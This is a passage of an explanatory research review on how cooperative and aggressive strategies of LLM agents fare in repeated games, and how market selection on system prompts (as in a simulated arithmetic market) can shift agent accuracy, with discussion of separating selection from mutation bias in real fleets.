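Aggressive strategies earn more than the cooperative partners they meet, but they provoke retaliation and so earn less than cooperative strategies earn with each other. A user's choice between the two attitudes is therefore a coordination game like Share-or-Guard at a low temptation, and the cooperative attitude earns more once about 22 per cent of the others are cooperative. After GPT-4o criticised and revised its strategies, the aggressive ones earned less than the cooperative ones against every type of partner, so users would have had no reason to choose them.

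Accidental moves weakened this protection. In one test, each choice had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite. Populations using Claude's revised strategies started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents. They became entirely aggressive in 37 per cent of runs with these errors and 16 per cent without them, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The researchers suggest that errors make aggression harder to recognise, because a defection may be an accident.

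The two simulations differ largely in whether an agent can respond to the particular partner who defected. In the larger groups, a player learned only how many others had cooperated. Random matching also removes this ability, and Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repeated play deteriorates drastically when partners vary. Contracts, which make payments depend on what the players do, and mediators, which players can let decide for them, worked best among capable models. Both change the game being played, much as a provider's quotas would.

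### Separating selection from mutation bias

Users also choose assistants for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as price, and these choices can unintentionally change how assistants behave. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim and colleagues simulated 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The model that rewrote the prompts was given no information about the market.

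One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another accepted wrong answers but charged 1 unit for every token of output. A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two randomly chosen agents.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
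| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, agents in the second market wrote about 309 tokens per answer and earned 100 units, so they lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt within five rounds. Agents whose prompts led to shorter answers survived longer, including one whose prompt began "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get these problems right. Nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers, and the agents did not know the rules or their own results.

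The same could happen to sharing if it tends to accompany something users care about. For example, waiting for a busy service takes time, so users who prefer fast assistants might select Guards without comparing how assistants treat others.

The neutral condition estimates mutation bias. Agents leave and reproduce at random there, so prompts that give accurate answers have no advantage, and any consistent change across runs must come from the rewriting. Accuracy rose by 29 points on average, probably because the rewritten prompts tended to ask for more elaborate answers. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to affect how the results from the two markets are interpreted. Compared with the neutral condition, the charge per token lowered final accuracy by 57 points instead of 27, and the fines raised it by 27 points instead of 57.

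Such subtraction is only approximate. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits how much selection can add to an upward bias. The replacement rates also differed. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round, about as many as the market that charged for tokens, but the market with fines replaced only 0.74, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the improvement in the market with fines came from mutation bias.

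A study of a real fleet would need a similar control. If sharing declined over a year of updates, the new models might be more inclined to guard, or users might be switching to set-ups that guard because guarding brings higher payoffs. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate these explanations in their donor game. The two causes need different remedies, because a developer can retrain a biased model, but users would keep choosing set-ups that guard until someone changed the payoffs.

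In the control fleet, operators would adopt new models at the usual pace but assign them to agents at random, and users could not copy one another. Researchers could then test each agent on the same records of past dealings just before and just after its update. Counting the Sharers that become Guards and the Guards that become Sharers would give a mutation rate for each direction. Researchers cannot derive these rates from theory, and Bergin and Lipman showed that almost any long-run outcome is possible if the rates are left unspecified.

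For instance, suppose that updates turn 10 of 200 Sharers into Guards and 4 of 200 Guards into Sharers, an estimated bias towards guarding of 2.5 to 1. In the earlier example of ten agents at x = 1 and β = 0.1, a bias of 1.35 to 1 was enough to cancel the advantage of sharing. But counts this small could easily differ by chance, and agents that received the same model are not independent observations. Pilgrim and colleagues faced the same problem with prompts that descended from a common ancestor, so they counted each run, rather than each agent, as one observation. The equivalent in a fleet is to count each update, so even a study of thousands of agents might need several years of releases to measure the bias well.
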